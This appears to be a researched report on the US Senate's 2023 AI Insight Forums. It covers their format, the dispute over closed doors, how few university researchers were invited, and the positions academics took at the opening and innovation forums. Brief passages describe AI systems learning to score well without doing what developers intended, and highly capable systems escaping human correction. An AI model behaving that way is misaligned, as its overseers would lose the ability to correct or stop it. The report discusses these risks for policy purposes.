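# University researchers in the 2023 Senate AI Insight Forums

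## How the Senate's AI Insight Forums came about and how they worked

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed discussions about artificial intelligence that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held with three other senators between 13 September and 6 December 2023. The senators brought in company executives, investors, union leaders, civil rights advocates and a smaller number of university researchers, and asked them what Congress should do about AI. In May 2024 the four senators published their conclusions in a non-binding policy roadmap.

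The forums came after a spring of public warnings about AI. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, were among the lead signatories, along with Elon Musk. By December the letter had nearly 34,000 signatures, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running account of the forums on the news site Tech Policy Press.

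In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Russell signed again, and this time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did too, perhaps because the statement didn't commit them to anything specific.

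Both texts respond to the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual work. Forum participants set that threshold differently, so two people who disagreed about when AGI would arrive may have been talking about different things. The signatories' main technical worry was alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern model on data and reward outputs that score well, rather than programming its behaviour line by line, so it can learn to score well without learning what they wanted. If such a system were also very capable, people might no longer be able to correct or stop it, which researchers call loss of control.

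### Why Schumer did not want to rely on hearings

By April 2023 Schumer had pledged to develop bipartisan AI legislation, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. On 21 June he explained how he would do it in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS 2023). He said Congress had a long history to work from on labour, health care and defence but very little on AI, and even the experts were unsure which questions lawmakers should ask. He thought hearings, in which each senator asks about a subject of their choice for five minutes, were a poor way to find out. They were also slow, and he expected the technology to change before the Senate acted. He wanted people with opposing views to argue around one table, "doing years of work in a matter of months".

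The four hosts later gave another reason in the roadmap they issued as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, writing that AI does not fall neatly under any single Senate committee. Schumer's speech supports this, since he named five committee chairs whom he expected to develop proposals.

The other half of the speech was a set of aims, the SAFE Innovation Framework. Innovation came first, and Schumer called it the "North Star". The four letters stand for conditions on it:

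- **Security** covered the use of AI by foreign adversaries and domestic rogue groups, and also the security of people's jobs. Schumer compared the threat to the middle class with globalisation, where Congress had been too slow to help those who lost work.
- **Accountability** meant rules against companies that track children, exploit people with addictions or let racial bias into hiring, and credit and payment for artists and inventors whose work others use.
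- **Foundations** meant democracy, and elections above all. Schumer warned that campaigns might use convincing fabricated footage of candidates as early as 2024.
- **Explainability** meant that a user should be able to find out, in simple terms, why a system gave one answer and not another. Schumer thought this perhaps the greatest challenge of all.

Only the last of these came close to a rule. Schumer wanted to require companies to build such explanations, without forcing them to reveal their algorithms. The framework proposed no agency, licence or test, and it left the hardest choices as questions for the forums.

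One of those questions was the right balance between private and open AI systems. Anyone can download, run and modify an open model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Most people at the forums called such models "open source". OpenAI kept GPT-4's parameters private and sold access to the model, while Meta gave away Llama 2 in July 2023. Schumer told VentureBeat that month that bad people could use open models, but that the country also could not let three companies dominate the field.

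### The hosts and the programme

Schumer chose his co-hosts to balance the parties. He and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico were the Democrats, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana were the Republicans. Young told the Associated Press that he had joined largely to make sure that Congress acted but did not overreach (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). Over the summer, the four held three briefings for all senators, the last of them classified, before the forums began in September.

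| No. | Date in 2023 | Subject | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Inaugural forum | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | AI and the workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses of AI | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
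| 8 | 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

The speakers add up to 165, the total that Fortune (2023) gave when the series ended. This total counts a few people twice, including the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, because they came twice. The roadmap lists 31 people for the first forum instead of 22. The nine extra people all came from organisations already represented, which is consistent with an Axios report that Schumer had asked those who would miss the afternoon session to send a senior deputy.

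In June, Schumer had listed alignment with transparency and explainability, as if it were a matter of understanding a model's answers. By December, the hosts had moved it to the eighth forum, whose full title was then "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The blander title in the table comes from the roadmap.

On 30 October, two days before the third and fourth forums, President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Among other provisions, it set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which developers had to tell the federal government about a model's training, the protection of its parameters and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than public estimates gave for any model then in existence, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order seems to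 have made little difference to the Senate discussions that week. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who attended the fourth forum, told Miller that it had not affected the discussion at all. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### In the room

The first forum ran for most of a day, with a morning and an afternoon session. Each guest had three minutes to open on a subject of their choice, and then the hosts guided the questioning. Later forums were much shorter. The second lasted three hours, and several of the others lasted two. Sixteen guests sharing two hours would have seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke. Dominique Harrison, a researcher on racial equity, told Miller that at the fourth forum there had not been time to raise her hand again on discrimination in banking.

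The senators described themselves as moderators. The guests were supposed to debate each other while senators and their staff listened. By Schumer's count, more than 60 senators came to the first forum. Guests told VentureBeat that about 20 senators attended at least part of the second, along with some 60 staff. At the eighth, on catastrophic risk, Miller lists only Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla besides the host senators, although staff helped to fill the room. About six senators therefore heard whatever Bengio and Russell said there about loss of control, and the rest of the Senate could learn of it only from staff or in writing.

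### What the forums left on record

A Senate hearing leaves a fuller record. The vast majority of hearings are open, and a committee must vote to close one, for reasons specified in the Senate's rules, according to *Hearings in the U.S. Senate*, a guide by Congress's own research staff at the Congressional Research Service. Witnesses submit a written statement, summarise it aloud, sometimes under oath, and then take questions from the committee's members. The minority party can also call witnesses. A committee must keep a transcript or recording even of a closed meeting unless a majority votes otherwise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings*. A later edition of that guide (Heitshusen, 2026) adds that the record can include witnesses' answers to follow-up questions and letters from people who never appeared.

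No committee ran the forums, and the hosts released no transcript. Senator Chuck Schumer's office did post the guests' written statements, which are much like prepared testimony at a hearing. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists statements from 15 of the 17 guests, with none from Amanda Ballantyne of the union federation AFL-CIO or Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Guests could submit up to five pages each, far more than 17 people could read aloud in two hours. A statement is firm evidence of what a researcher wanted the Senate to know, but it does not prove that the researcher made the point in the room or that any senator read it.

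The only accounts of the discussion itself are what people chose to tell reporters. Jalonick and O'Brien based their account of the first forum's debate on a single attendee, who stayed anonymous because of the forum's rules. Some reports support or add to each other. Schumer said that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and Senator Maria Cantwell described the same scene in Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023). Schumer also mentioned a proposal for $32 billion of public money without saying whose it was. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence, attributed it to Schmidt in Roll Call's *There’s consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023).

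Guests who gave interviews are better represented in this kind of record. Russell spoke to Miller at length after the eighth forum, so his view of what happened there is well known, while a guest who gave no interviews left only a statement. The hosts' summaries, one paragraph per forum at the back of the roadmap, do not identify who said what.

### The argument over closed doors

The objections began before the first forum opened. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023) quoted Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, as saying, "We have a forum for doing that. It's called a hearing." Warren pointed out that in a hearing, executives sometimes testify under oath and senators get to ask them hard questions. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend. Miller reported that some journalists called the event "scripted political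 theater". In June, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, had written to Schumer about the summer briefings, arguing that Congress should hold public hearings and put on record any risks that senators had identified.

Critics made two complaints. The first was that the public could not watch, which was true of all nine forums. The second was that most senators could not speak. Reports of this concern the opening day, when only the four hosts could ask questions. Warren had a particular reason to object because she had just called for an investigation into Musk's satellite company over the war in Ukraine, and Musk was sitting in front of her.

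The hosts defended the forums mainly by saying that they allowed candour. Schumer said after the first forum that the guests had talked to each other "unvarnished" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*), and the roadmap makes the same case for all nine. Schumer also compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that funds American chip-making. Some critics of the technology industry disagreed with Warren. Bernie Sanders saw nothing wrong with a dialogue, and Ted Cruz thought the objection odd.

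Before the series began, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist whom Schumer invited to the second forum, told VentureBeat that people can be more direct when they are not confined to public talking points, but that nobody can hold them to what they say. That seems right, and it makes the candour argument hard to test. As Confino (2023) noted in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, the recommendations that executives gave reporters after the first forum largely tracked their companies' interests. The executives may have been franker inside the forum, but outsiders cannot tell whether they were.

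The hosts had stronger evidence for their claim that the forums did not replace the Senate's committee work. The day before the first forum, a Judiciary subcommittee had questioned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, in public, and by the end of that week the Senate had held around a dozen hearings on AI. Young promised that the committees would stay "in the driver's seat" on legislation. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer also promised the guests that senators would listen and learn, and then rely on the committees to lead. When the last two forums ended on 6 December, Rounds told the press that it was time for the committees to step in and say what interested them.

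## Which university researchers were invited

Twenty of the 169 people who took part in the forums, about 12%, held a university post when they spoke. Five of them came to the forum on innovation and four to the one on catastrophic risk. The opening forum had one, and the forum on national security had none.

The participant lists at the back of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap contain 169 names, 17 of them with a current university post. The lists have 174 entries because five people appear twice: Eric Schmidt, Alex Karp of the software company Palantir, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association, Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project (a think tank that Schmidt chairs) and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO.

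The count of seventeen is slightly too low because the roadmap came out in May 2024 and some of its job titles date from then. It lists Alex Stamos as a former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studies online abuse. Miller, who listed the guests as the forums happened, identified him as its director.

The roadmap also lists most people under only one affiliation. It lists Max Tegmark, who was also a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), only as president of the Future of Life Institute. It lists Zachary Lipton, who also taught at Carnegie Mellon University, only as chief scientific officer of Abridge, a health-care AI company.

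The figure of 20 includes everyone who held a teaching, research or leadership post at a university on the day of the forum, whatever organisation they represented. It excludes people on leave at a company and policy staff at think tanks attached to universities.

| Forum | Name | University | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaugural | Deborah Raji | California, Berkeley | Algorithmic auditing |
| 2. Innovation | Tyler Cowen | George Mason | Economics |
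| 2. Innovation | Jodi Forlizzi | Carnegie Mellon | Computer science |
| 2. Innovation | Kofi Nyarko | Morgan State | Electrical and computer engineering |
| 2. Innovation | Max Tegmark | MIT | Physics and AI |
| 2. Innovation | Suresh Venkatasubramanian | Brown | Computer and data science |
| 3. Workforce | Daron Acemoglu | MIT | Economics |
| 3. Workforce | José-Marie Griffiths | Dakota State | University president |
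| 3. Workforce | Anton Korinek | Virginia | Economics |
| 4. High-impact uses | Surya Mattu | Princeton | Information technology policy |
| 4. High-impact uses | Arvind Narayanan | Princeton | Computer science |
| 4. High-impact uses | Julia Stoyanovich | New York University | Computer and data science |
| 5. Elections | Alex Stamos | Stanford | Online abuse and security |
| 6. Privacy and liability | Zachary Lipton | Carnegie Mellon | Machine learning |
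| 6. Privacy and liability | Ganesh Sitaraman | Vanderbilt | Law |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | Cynthia Rudin | Duke | Computer science |
| 8. Risk | Yoshua Bengio | Montreal | Computer science |
| 8. Risk | Renée Cummings | Virginia | Data science |
| 8. Risk | Stuart Russell | California, Berkeley | Computer science |
| 8. Risk | Alexander Titus | Southern California | AI and biotechnology |

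The table leaves out academic ranks because the sources differ on some of them. For example, the roadmap lists Sitaraman as an assistant professor, while Miller lists him as holding a named chair, which universities normally reserve for senior staff.

The 20 researchers came from 15 universities, all in the United States except the University of Montreal. No researcher spoke at more than one forum. Most submitted a written statement, but *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Senator Schumer's office, has none from Cowen, so his contribution is harder to trace.

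### Which disciplines they came from

Eleven of the 20 researchers worked in computing or data science, and Mattu, Stamos and Titus worked in research groups close to those fields. Several studied how AI systems affect people. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* described Raji as an expert on algorithmic auditing, which means checking automated systems for errors and bias. In *Statement of Julia Stoyanovich* (2023), Stoyanovich told the senators that she worked on ways to build legal requirements and ethical norms into the design of AI systems.

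Economics was a distant second, with three people. Two of them, including Korinek, spoke at the workforce forum. According to Hendrick (2023), in *Addressing the US Senate, UVA Darden Professor Urges Scenario Planning*, Korinek had joint appointments in the University of Virginia's business school and economics department.

Sitaraman was the only law professor, and nobody on the roster came as a philosopher, political scientist or medical researcher. The forum on elections had no university expert on elections, and the one that covered copyright had no law professor. The fourth forum dealt with health care, housing, education and criminal justice, but all three of its academics were technologists.

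Some attendees had some of the missing expertise, but most of them represented organisations with a stake in the outcome. On copyright, the senators could ask Ben Sheffner, a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, or the head of the actors' union, but the two wanted different things from Congress. A copyright scholar might have helped the senators judge between them. Reif (2023) made a related point at the second forum in *Statement of Rafael Reif*, which counted the social sciences, ethics and the humanities among the fields that contribute to AI.

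### People who are hard to classify

Tegmark is the most debatable inclusion because he was employed as a university researcher but invited as an advocate. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023) is signed with both his titles and describes his research at MIT on how opaque AI systems work. It also sets out the position of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter calling for a pause in AI training.

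The same problem arises with Lipton. In *Focusing the AI Policy Conversation*, Lipton (2023) gave both his university and company affiliations and said he was writing in a personal capacity, but Miller discusses his recommendations among those of industry participants.

Other company guests are easier to leave out:

- **Aleksander Mądry** came as OpenAI's head of preparedness, the team that studies catastrophic risks from its models. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, does not mention MIT, where he directed a machine-learning centre and co-led a policy forum. NBC Connecticut later reported that he was on leave from both roles.
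- **Ali Farhadi** ran the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, and Farhadi introduced himself to the senators only as its chief executive. Axios' *Allen Institute CEO* (2024) described him six months later as a professor at the University of Washington too. He probably held that post when he spoke, which would make the total 21.
- **Jared Kaplan and Andrew Ng** both have academic backgrounds, but the roadmap lists them only as a co-founder of Anthropic and the managing partner of the investment firm AI Fund. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, likewise signed only for Anthropic.

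Most people would call two guests from the second forum academics, but this roster leaves them out. Schumer's office listed Alondra Nelson as a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which does academic research but is not a university. Excluding her is a little artificial, and it leaves the roster without a sociologist. Rafael Reif, who spoke in support of university research, signed as president emeritus of MIT, and the roadmap lists him as a former president. Neither title is a current job, but he belongs in the count if he still held a faculty chair.

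Some guests came from think tanks at universities. Huey-Meei Chang and Anna Puglisi worked for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises governments on technology and security. In *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, Puglisi is the only guest whose organisation has a university in its name. Ben Ginsberg, who attended the elections forum, was a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford.

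The Brennan Center for Justice sent Lawrence Norden to the fifth forum and Faiza Patel to the ninth. The roadmap's entry for Norden places the centre at New York University, but Miller treats it as a civil society group, which fits its work on voting rights and civil liberties. Mutale Nkonde is a similar case. Nkonde is listed as head of the non-profit AI for the People, but also signed as a policy fellow at the University of Oxford's Oxford Internet Institute.

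Mattu and Stamos were close to this group because their teams were based in policy centres at Princeton and Stanford. The roster includes them because they led research groups. Counting them as policy staff instead would reduce the total to 18.

The next table shows how much depends on the rule. Each row from the second onwards adds people to the row above it.

| Who counts | Total | Share of 169 |
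|---|---|---|
| Only people the roadmap lists as professors | 13 | 8% |
| Anyone it lists with a current university post | 17 | 10% |
| Also Stamos, Tegmark and Lipton (the rule used here) | 20 | 12% |
| Also Farhadi and Mądry | 22 | 13% |
| Also Nelson and Reif | 24 | 14% |
| Also Chang, Puglisi, Ginsberg, Norden, Patel and Nkonde | 30 | 18% |

Even the most generous rule leaves academics with fewer than one place in five.

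### How the count compares with Miller's

Miller counted 108 attendees at the first six forums, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (which includes think tanks, labour unions and campaign groups) and 14 from academia. The rule used above gives 15 academics for the same forums. The totals match without Lipton, whom Miller seems to have counted under industry, but Miller doesn't name the 14, so the match could be a coincidence. By either count, industry had about three attendees for every academic.

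The first seven forums had about as many university researchers as guests from unions. The roster above lists 16 university researchers at those forums, and Miller counted 13 union guests among the 127 attendees.

Miller's total leaves out the nine extra people whom the roadmap lists for the first forum, including Nick Clegg of Meta and Kent Walker of Google. None of the nine came from a university. Seddiq reported beforehand, in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, that the hosts planned for deputies to replace some executives after lunch. Raji was therefore one of 22 speakers in the morning and 31 over the whole day.

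### The argument over balance

The guest list for the first forum drew complaints as soon as it was public. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 chief executives of technology companies among the 22 guests. That figure is too high if it means serving chief executives. The roadmap shows nine, and the article's examples include Bill Gates and Schmidt, who had both stepped down years earlier. The list was still lopsided enough to justify the complaints, with nine serving chief executives and one university researcher.

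Lazzaro (2023) reported in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* that the hosts had invited a few ethics researchers. The article also quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, who said the invited group was the one to assemble if staffers "want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities". A prominent AI researcher, who would not be named, told Seddiq that it was hard to hold a serious debate in a closed meeting tilted towards corporations.

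Some critics had concerns other than the number of professors invited. Triveni Gandhi, who worked on responsible AI at the software company Dataiku, wanted Congress to hear from companies of all sizes. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, asked whether the forum adequately represented the public's concerns. Senator Warren worried that the technology companies could lobby Congress with nobody there to push back.

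In the opening remarks that Senate Democrats published, Schumer told the guests that the first group was already "very balanced". He said the Senate needed sceptics as well as developers, and he identified sceptics in labour, civil rights groups and the industry itself. He didn't mention universities, though a week earlier, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*, he had included "research" among the fields he was bringing together, along with business, defence, labour and the arts.

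The hosts eventually wrote in their roadmap that they aimed to include "academia and civil society" in each forum, a category that runs from AI researchers and think tanks to unions and civil rights leaders. The category is so broad that a forum could easily meet this aim without any university researchers, as the national security forum did. Miller judged that forum perhaps the least balanced of the nine.

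Stoyanovich viewed the series as a whole more favorably. She told Miller that she had been unhappy with the first forum, which was perhaps the most visible, but was glad that later ones included more diverse voices. Miller counted seven guests from industry and three from academia at Stoyanovich's forum. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, reached a similar verdict in December. He quoted Mike Capps, who ran the AI company Howso and spoke at the seventh forum, as saying that by the end there were "a lot of folks who do real work".

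Stoyanovich's account fits the numbers for the period she was describing, but the early gains for university researchers mostly did not last. She was speaking after the fourth forum, and university researchers had made up 11 of the 52 speakers at the second, third and fourth, or about a fifth. They were 4 of the 53 speakers at the next three. Their share rose back to nearly a quarter at the eighth forum, but the ninth, held on the same day, had no university researchers. Guests from advocacy groups and unions made some of the later forums more varied, so Lazzaro and Capps may well be right about diversity in general.

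## September and October 2023: the opening forum and the forum on innovation

Deborah Raji was the only university researcher at the first forum, on 13 September. According to her CV, she had started a PhD in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021, and she was still a student there. She was also a fellow at Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser. The other guests included Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Bill Gates.

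In MIT Technology Review's *An inside look at Congress’s first AI regulation forum* (2023), Raji told the journalist Ryan-Mosley that she thought the day had been more of a rallying effort than a real chance to discuss policy. She also worried that the chief executives exaggerated what AI can do, and she wanted to hear more from people who did not speak for companies.

Raji had seen early on that an AI product does not have to be powerful to fail. In 2017, as an intern at the machine-learning company Clarifai, she helped to train a model to filter out explicit images. She discovered only by looking at the results that it also flagged harmless pictures, disproportionately those of people of colour. The explicit images in the training data showed a wider range of people than the stock photographs used as examples of safe content, so the model had in effect learned to associate people of colour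 with explicit material.

Most of the news from the first forum was about hopes and fears that assume very capable AI. Ryan-Mosely noted that early coverage gave a lot of attention to Musk's talk of "civilizational risks". In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer told reporters that Gates had talked about feeding the hungry and another guest about curing cancer, and that some had raised doomsday scenarios. Raji's complaint about exaggeration counts against both the hopes and the fears, at least for the products that companies were selling in 2023. Schumer also mentioned bias and lost jobs among the harms that government should limit, though several other guests could have raised those too.

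### The show of hands for regulation

Schumer asked the guests whether government was needed to "play a role" in regulating AI, and all of them raised their hands. He took this as a message that Congress had to try to act, but the question was broad enough for a yes from both someone who wanted a licence for every large model and someone who wanted a few technical standards. Miller reported that the guests disagreed about the next step. Some wanted a new AI agency, while others preferred existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

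Although the companies raised their hands, nobody at the forum proposed or promised even voluntary commitments, according to Miller. A day earlier, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, which were all at the forum, had joined a set of voluntary commitments for the White House that included thorough testing of AI systems before release. Schumer did not think such promises were enough, because he expected "rogue companies" to ignore them and drag the others down to the lowest standard. Randi Weingarten, who attended as president of the American Federation of Teachers, took a similar position. The union's *AFT’s Weingarten Calls for AI Guardrails, Smart Regulation* urged Congress not to leave oversight to the companies that had created AI.

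Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg reportedly left positive about the meeting but doubtful that Congress was ready to regulate. Several senators also worried that the forum would lead nowhere. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, was more enthusiastic and told the press that she had expected "a nothingburger" but had learned a lot.

### What the investors wanted

Schumer opened the second forum, on 24 October, by reminding the guests of those raised hands. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Miller that the show of hands had settled whether to regulate, but not what to regulate or how. He thought the rest was "a question of degree".

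The degrees differed widely. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had published a manifesto a week earlier. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported his argument that AI might save lives, so any pause that lets people die of preventable causes "is a form of murder". To Miller, Andreessen appeared to equate regulation with murder. The argument Axios reported is narrower, because it is about pausing AI development, which many rules would not do. It would still count against any rule that delays a useful product, such as a licence that a developer must wait for.

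John Doerr, chair of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, sounded much more moderate. In *Written Statement*, Doerr (2023) named factual errors, bias, privacy and disinformation as problems to address, and called for "prudent safeguards" but did not describe any. He was far more specific about what government should provide, such as computing power for researchers and start-ups, and green cards for graduate students in computer science.

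Doerr's clearest view on regulation was opposition to proposed antitrust changes that would make it harder for large companies to buy start-ups. Doerr pointed out that 836 start-ups were acquired in 2019, while only 82 went public. Investors in start-ups need one or the other to get their money back, so Kleiner Perkins had a direct interest in the antitrust rules.

Other business guests may have gone further. Venkatasubramanian told Henshall (2023), who covered the forum for Time, that he was "pleasantly surprised" to hear many people from business argue forcefully for regulation. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Miller that the tension over regulation was very visible but did not feel insurmountable. The next day Schumer told the Senate that everybody at the forum had agreed that government had to be involved (*Majority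 Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*), though if that included Andreessen, the agreement ruled out very little.

### Tegmark's five recommendations

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who ran the Future of Life Institute, made the most demanding proposals of any academic at the second forum. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) divided AI into three kinds. Narrow systems do one task or work in one field. Controllable general-purpose systems do many tasks about as well as the brightest people, and do a few tasks better. Uncontrollable systems, often called superintelligence, far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work.

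Tegmark argued that narrow and controllable systems could deliver nearly all the benefits that anyone had yet thought of, so nobody needed to build uncontrollable ones. The leading companies were trying to build them anyway, and he quoted Altman's remark from January 2023 that the bad outcome was "lights out for all of us". His five recommendations follow from this:

1. Developers would need an independent audit and a licence before they deployed a highly capable general-purpose system, or a narrow one for a high-risk use such as critical infrastructure. They would have to prove that the system was suitable, so a regulator who was left in doubt would refuse. Auditors would check safety and security plans before training began, and then weigh the system's risks against its benefits before release. Monitoring would continue for as long as the system existed, as it does for medicines. Uncontrollable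 systems would get no licence at all until there were sufficient protocols to keep them in check.
2. Developers of advanced AI would have to meet cybersecurity standards, so that adversaries could not steal the most powerful systems and use them against the United States. Anyone who bought or rented large amounts of computing hardware, or started a large training run, would have to register with the government. Officials would then know who was able to build such systems and could respond faster in an emergency.
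3. Congress would set up one federal authority for general-purpose AI. Existing agencies could mostly handle narrow AI in their own fields, such as finance or health care, but a general-purpose model cuts across all of them. The new body would also advise the other agencies.
4. Developers of advanced general-purpose systems would be liable for the harm their systems cause. Tegmark wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover text or images that an AI system generates. This would apply even when a user had written the prompt, so a company could not treat its model's output as the user's own speech.
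5. The government would spend more on research into AI safety, including better ways to measure the risks of advanced systems and to counter misuse.

Tegmark presented all this as a way to protect innovation, and his main example was nuclear power. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The company that made the faulty mechanism had not warned its customers, although its engineers had already found the flaw. Tegmark argued that stricter oversight could probably have prevented the accident, and that the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years after it.

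An investor could use Tegmark's example against him. By Tegmark's own account, public reaction and the costly measures that followed stopped the industry, and Andreessen would presumably call those measures overregulation. The example helps Tegmark only if early rules would have been effective and cheaper than the later ones. That is plausible for a known flaw that nobody reported, but less clear for AI systems whose flaws nobody has found yet.

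His three categories have a similar weakness. He defined superintelligence as uncontrollable, but one of the main disagreements among AI researchers is whether people could control such a system. A developer that thought it could control its system would say the system belonged in the middle category. The licensing proposal partly deals with this by requiring the developer to prove that it could.

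Licensing had some support in Congress at the time. Henshall described a legislative framework that would require licences and independent audits for models like GPT-4 and make companies legally responsible for harm. A "light touch" bill would instead let companies certify their own systems as safe. The four hosts had just introduced their own bill, which was much more modest than Tegmark's plan. According to Miller, it would create a programme to reward people who find bugs, and order reports on data sharing, financial regulation and military uses of AI.

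### Where the academics disagreed

Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles, and Venkatasubramanian had helped write it. Like Tegmark, both wanted binding rules, but their main reason was the harm AI was already doing.

Nelson (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, named harms such as discrimination, wrongful imprisonment and denied mortgages, and argued that a lack of regulation was "handcuffing innovation" because nobody knew what the rules would be. She gave examples of rules that had produced better technology. The Clean Air Act encouraged car makers to use catalytic converters, and federal noise rules led to quieter planes. These are good examples, although they all concern harms that officials could already measure.

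Nelson also listed seven points of what she called "burgeoning consensus":

- AI systems should be safe and effective for everyone.
- People need data privacy protections.
- Companies should at least tell people when they are using AI.
- People should be free to opt out.
- The law should protect people from all forms of discrimination by AI.
- AI should work for national security and not against it.
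- The United States should set international standards and not let others set them.

Tegmark could have agreed with every point Nelson made, but none deals with loss of control. Nelson ended by writing that "now is not the time to pause" and that Congress should act. This reads like a reply to the open letter from Tegmark's institute, though she may have meant only that Congress should not wait.

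Venkatasubramanian and Tegmark disagreed more sharply about who should be allowed to build advanced AI. In *The AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Venkatasubramanian (2023) argued that access to the most powerful tools must be open to everyone, because more people would contribute ideas, a few companies would face real competition, and outsiders could find security flaws. That August, at the White House's prompting, members of the public had tested generative AI models at the hacker conference DEF CON. Tegmark wanted a regulator to be able to restrict the publication of a model's trained parameters, because nobody can take them back once they are published.

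The two positions are compatible on testing, since outsiders can look for flaws in a model without owning a copy of it. They are harder to reconcile on building models, because a licence that few developers could get would keep out the newcomers Venkatasubramanian wanted to help.

The two were close on accountability. Venkatasubramanian wanted companies to show their work to an independent authority because he did not think evaluating themselves was enough. That rules out the self-certification in the "light touch" bill. He pointed out that makers of cars, planes and drugs already show their work without losing their trade secrets, although companies often object that they would have to reveal theirs.

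Venkatasubramanian was also the academic most critical of industry. He argued that investors and chief executives presented fairness and innovation as competing goals, while researchers had shown that work on one could advance the other. For example, methods for explaining an AI system's decisions had helped scientists find new patterns in astronomy and chemistry. He said companies had "sat on their hands" and fired staff who tried to protect people. He attributed much of this to incentives. Executives had told him that a company that adopts careful practices alone may lose out to competitors that don't, which is a reason for a law that applies to all of them.

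Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University started from a problem close to Raji's, that much AI does not work. In *Statement to the US Senate*, Forlizzi (2023) told the senators that nearly 85% of companies' AI projects fail before deployment, and that nearly 40% of the rest fail afterwards. These figures call for some caution, because their footnote cites a newspaper article about layoffs at Amazon. Forlizzi's reasons for failure are more useful. A model may perform too badly, cost more than it earns, or offer its users nothing they want, or its bias may be discovered too late to fix.

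Forlizzi's main evidence came from research with UNITE HERE, a union of hotel workers. Some hotels use software to tell housekeepers which room to clean next. Housekeepers used to choose an order that was easier on their bodies, but the software sends them back and forth along corridors with carts that weigh 200 to 300 pounds (about 90 to 135 kg). It may also assign several rooms in a row that need heavy cleaning because guests have just checked out. The housekeepers repeatedly told the researchers that the software wasted their time.

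Forlizzi asked companies to involve workers in designing the systems they will use, and to look for risks while still choosing what to build. Forlizzi also asked the government to fund research into how to design AI for particular kinds of workplace, and to pay for digital training, especially for older workers. Forlizzi had seen why workplaces matter in an earlier study of a hospital robot that did the same job in two identically built wings. Staff who cared for cancer patients saw the robot very differently from staff who cared for new mothers.

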